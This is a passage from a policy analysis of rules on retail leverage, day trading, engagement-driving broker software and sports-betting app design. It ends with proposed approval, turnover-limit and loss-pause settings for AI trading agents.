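ESMA reports that after the caps took effect in the EU, the number of retail CFD accounts, the amount traded and the money in the accounts fell. Customers' average costs also fell significantly, and brokers forcibly closed fewer positions. The share of accounts that made money hardly changed. Some brokers responded with new charges, such as inactivity fees, which give customers a reason to trade more.

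Pelster (2022), in *The leverage substitution*, measured the effect on individuals by comparing 28,694 EU customers of an international trading platform with 21,002 customers elsewhere whom the rules didn't cover. EU customers' average leverage on share CFDs fell from 6.6 to 4.7, and their average return per trade rose by 1.24 percentage points relative to the other group. The average trade in the data lost 3.4%, so this is a big improvement but not enough to make trading profitable.

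Customers also took risks in other ways, moving into shares that were about 7% more volatile and trading more cryptocurrencies. The risk of a trade is roughly its leverage times the volatility of the asset, so cutting leverage from 6.6 to 4.7 would have reduced risk by 29% if customers had kept trading the same shares. Accounting for the more volatile shares brings the estimate down to 24%. The heaviest users of leverage switched to riskier shares the most, and their returns did not improve significantly more than other people's. Pelster included only people who traded on the platform both before and after the change, so the results leave out anyone who quit or moved to another broker.

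An earlier American cap had larger effects. In October 2010, regulators limited leverage on retail currency trading to 50:1 for major currencies and 20:1 for others. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compared American traders with Europeans, who had no such cap at the time. The cap reduced trading volume by 23%. The Americans who used the most leverage had been losing 44% of their money a month, and the cap reduced those losses by about 18 percentage points.

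Most of the improvement came from trading less and paying lower costs, not from choosing better trades. Bid-ask spreads didn't widen, so the cap doesn't seem to have made trading more expensive for everyone else. Regulators had announced their plan nine months earlier, but Heimer and Simsek found that the announcement alone had no significant effect on trading or returns. They take this as a sign that a hard limit works better than a warning, though news of a future rule is a weak substitute for telling people clearly how much they lose.

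Australia's results look the most impressive, but they come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Australia adopted similar rules in March 2021, and ASIC (2022) reports that retail customers' net losses fell by 91% over the first six months, from A$372 million to A$33 million a quarter. The number of losing accounts halved. However, net losses can change a lot from one quarter to the next as markets move. The rules also did not make CFDs safe. In the 2024 financial year, losing customers still lost about A$115 million a quarter, although that figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. The rules expire in May 2027, and *ASIC Sets Q4 Consultation on CFD Leverage Rules Ahead of 2027 Expiry* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that ASIC will consult on extending them.

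### Customers who went elsewhere

Brokers argue that the European caps mainly pushed customers offshore. Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped* quotes a compliance chief who says most regulated brokers now have an offshore branch where retail customers can trade at the old limits, without European protections. In 2019 ESMA warned EU brokers against encouraging customers to move offshore. Nobody knows how many people left, because offshore brokers don't report their customer numbers.

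Poland tried to keep its traders by letting those it classes as experienced use leverage of up to 100:1. This may be better than losing them to unregulated brokers, but the Indian loss rates suggest that past trading is a poor test of who can handle high leverage.

The brokers also told Euromoney that the caps had barely changed how many of their customers made money. At FXCM the share who made money went from 28% to 26.6%, and at XTB the share who lost money fell from just under 71% to just under 65%. These figures are limited evidence about the caps' benefits because they don't include the size of the losses.

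There is good evidence that leverage caps reduce losses, particularly for people who stay with regulated brokers. The caps work less well for the most determined risk-takers, who can switch to riskier assets or leave those brokers.

### The American day-trading minimum

For about 25 years, Americans with margin accounts, which let customers borrow, needed at least $25,000 in the account to day trade frequently. The rule generally covered anyone who bought and sold the same security on the same day four or more times in five business days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) announced that the requirement would end on June 4, eight days after Robinhood opened to outside agents. Brokers have until October 2027 to switch to the new system.

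The new rule limits how much customers can risk with borrowed money instead of how often they trade. A customer must have enough money in the account to support the account's largest exposure at any point in the day. A broker can block trades that would break this limit, or work out the shortfall at the end of the day and ask for more money. Customers who repeatedly fail to pay can lose access to further borrowing for up to 90 days. On the rule's first day, Firstrade (2026) advertised a $2,000 minimum and no limit on the number of day trades.

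FINRA's main argument was that the old rule was out of date. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) explains that a primary reason for the rule was that commissions would eat up the returns of people who traded too much, but most brokers no longer charge commissions. Supporters of the new rule, including Robinhood, also called the old one confusing. Some argued that it could trap people in losing trades, because a customer who had made three day trades might hold a falling share overnight to avoid making a fourth. The new rule also covers options bought on the day they expire, which the old one did not.

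NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, opposed the change. It argued that commission-free apps can themselves harm inexperienced investors, that social media influencers encourage speculation, and that FINRA should have collected more evidence. FINRA's lawyer, Arkel (2026), replied that the new rule keeps the protection that matters by making customers put up enough money for the risks they take. He also pointed out that all but one of the more than 100 comments supported the change. That shows how unpopular the minimum was among people who want to day trade, but those who had lost money and stopped trading had little reason to comment.

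FINRA is right that the old rule was crude. It let someone with $30,000 day trade all year and restricted someone with $20,000, whatever their skill. But frequent trading can still be expensive now that commissions are gone. Suppose someone with $2,000 buys and sells shares worth the whole account once a day, about 250 times a year. A spread cost of 0.05% per round trip adds up to 12.5% of the account over the year, and 0.3% adds up to 75%. The new rule doesn't limit this trading, because the customer never borrows too much.

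The old minimum would also have slowed many AI agents that trade several times a day. But the average agent account at Robinhood holds about $1,250, which is too little for a margin account at most brokers. The change will matter more if people give agents larger sums.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

A broker can increase trading without offering leverage or bonuses by using software that learns which messages get customers to trade. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule covering technology that brokers and advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account and whether this put those interests ahead of the customer's. If so, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and could not have simply disclosed it.

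A broker's software might choose between a message about weekly options, which brings in an average of 60 cents in revenue, and one about an index fund, which brings in 2 cents. If the software takes revenue into account, it will usually send the options message. The broker could eliminate this conflict of interest by removing revenue from the calculation. But software that maximises clicks might still choose the options message, because options are more exciting, so the broker would also need to check what the software does in practice.

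Industry groups objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They also argued that existing rules already dealt with conflicts, often through disclosure, and that testing every tool would be expensive and might lead firms to drop useful ones. The complaint about breadth was fair, because a retirement calculator doesn't need the same checks as a chatbot that learns from each customer's trades.

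The SEC withdrew its 2023 proposal in June 2025. A year later, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, House Democrats asked the agency to revisit the issues and also raised the concern that models might favour certain companies, products or strategies because of their training data. The 2023 proposal would not have suited that problem well, because a model can be biased towards Nvidia without the broker gaining anything. A narrower rule could cover only software that adapts to individual customers and bar firms from using trading volume or revenue to decide how it behaves.

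### Betting apps and VIP managers

People who say sports betting apps harmed them are challenging the apps' design in court. Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* (2026) describes a lawsuit that two bettors filed in Philadelphia in March. The bettors allege that DraftKings and FanDuel designed their apps to be as addictive as possible, using notifications, parlays and *microbets*, which are bets on the next play or pitch. They are also suing the National Football League and the data company Genius Sports, which supply the live data that microbets need.

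Microbets let people bet far more often. Someone who stakes $20 on a match loses about 90 cents on average at a 4.5% margin. If the same person stakes $5 on each of 60 plays at that margin, the total staked is $300 and the average loss is $13.50. One of the plaintiffs bet more than $1.6 million on FanDuel and lost $133,000, or about 8% of what he staked. That rate is fairly ordinary, but he lost so much because he bet so often.

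The court still has to decide whether the apps caused the plaintiffs' gambling problems. According to their complaint, both men had bet before without serious trouble, but that doesn't show which features were responsible, or whether easy access from a phone would have been enough by itself.

The other plaintiff lost over $1.5 million on FanDuel, according to a letter that Senator Richard Blumenthal and two House members sent the company in August (Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026)). FanDuel gave him a VIP manager, champagne and Super Bowl tickets. While he was deep in debt, it sent him a personal Thanksgiving video from a baseball star. The lawmakers demanded that FanDuel end its VIP programme and asked whether it targets perks at customers who are losing or trying to cut back. FanDuel says it excludes customers who show "potentially problematic behavior" from its promotions.

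Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko, who also signed the letter, sponsor the SAFE Bet Act, a bill to set national standards for sports betting. It would stop sportsbooks from using AI to track an individual's bets, target offers at that person or create products such as microbets. A 2025 Illinois bill contains similar restrictions.

A ban on AI alone would have done little for the VIP customer, since a human manager was encouraging him to bet. But VIP managers are expensive, so companies reserve them for their biggest customers, while a chatbot could give the same personal attention to everyone. It would make more sense to ban behaviour such as offering perks to someone who is trying to stop, whether a person or a program does it. Any ban on tracking also needs an exception for protecting customers, because a company can't spot a customer who is chasing losses without looking at his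 bets.

### Approvals and limits for agents

Regulators wrote most of these rules before brokers offered AI agents, but the same ideas could apply to the agents' settings. The evidence comes from other products, so brokers should test each setting before regulators make it compulsory.

The simplest safeguard is to require users to approve each order by default. Robinhood already does this, and people often keep default settings, as employers have found when they enrol workers in pension plans automatically. Approval gives users a chance to catch a misunderstood instruction or reconsider a bad idea. It also takes competent users' time, and they may miss a good price while asleep. Approval can stop protecting users if an agent sends 15 requests a day and they tap "approve" without reading them.

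A broker could get around the default by advertising overnight trading until most customers switch approvals off. One answer is to let users approve a precise plan in advance, such as buying $100 of an index fund every Friday, but require approval when the agent chooses what to buy. Orders that only reduce risk, such as selling part of a leveraged position, could go through without approval.

Users should also set limits on losses and turnover before the agent starts. The American cap on leverage in currency trading helped traders mainly by reducing how much they traded, which suggests a turnover limit could help too. If someone with a $1,250 account limits yearly purchases to six times that amount, the agent can buy at most $7,500 of shares a year. At 0.3% per round trip, trading costs would be at most $22.50 a year.

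A turnover limit would seriously hinder a skilled market maker on a prediction market, who might make only a small profit on each contract and so need to trade thousands of times. Users should therefore be able to raise the limit, but only after a day's wait, so that they can't do it on impulse. Some would evade the limit by opening an account with another broker. Others might buy more volatile assets, as the customers in Pelster's study did, so an agent needs a dollar limit on losses as well as a limit on turnover. A loss limit can still fail if a price jumps, so the agent should not be able to borrow, or to sell options with unlimited potential losses, unless the user has separately agreed to it.

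### Prompts, pauses and pay

Assistants should not suggest trades unless the user has asked for suggestions. Notifications increased trading in the FCA's experiment, and an assistant could tailor them to each customer. A ban might make users miss useful news, so it should not cover warnings about large losses, technical faults or a need to deposit more money. Users could also ask for alerts about particular shares. Companies might try to evade the rule by ending every answer with a trading idea, or by getting users to sign up for a "morning briefing" that always contains one. Brokers should have to count those as suggestions too.

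A pause after large losses could stop people from immediately trying to win their money back. A bettor who starts with a $20 stake and doubles it after each loss will have lost $620 after five losses in a row. If the app had made him stop for a day after the second loss, he would have lost $60 that day. The evidence for pauses is weaker than the evidence for leverage caps, because a pause might only delay the next bet, and a bettor can open another app.

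A pause can also prevent sensible trades, such as a long-term investor buying more of an index fund after the whole market falls 20%. It should therefore block only new leveraged trades, short-term options and bets, and let users close existing positions.

The last setting applies to the company, which shouldn't pay staff or outside developers according to how much an assistant's users trade, or choose between versions of the assistant on that basis. The argument for this is mostly about incentives, because no public trials have compared assistants whose makers earn money in different ways. Banning all revenue from trading would be much more drastic, and could hurt careful customers with little money. If a broker replaced that revenue with a $5 monthly fee, a customer with $1,250 who makes two trades a year would pay $60 a year, or 4.8% of the account.

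A ban limited to pay and design decisions would avoid that drawback, but companies could evade it by rewarding "engagement" or "active users" instead of trades. Regulators would need to see which measures a company used when it tested different versions, and how each version affected customers' trading. If the company kept the version that made people trade 10% more, it should have to show that those customers were better off.
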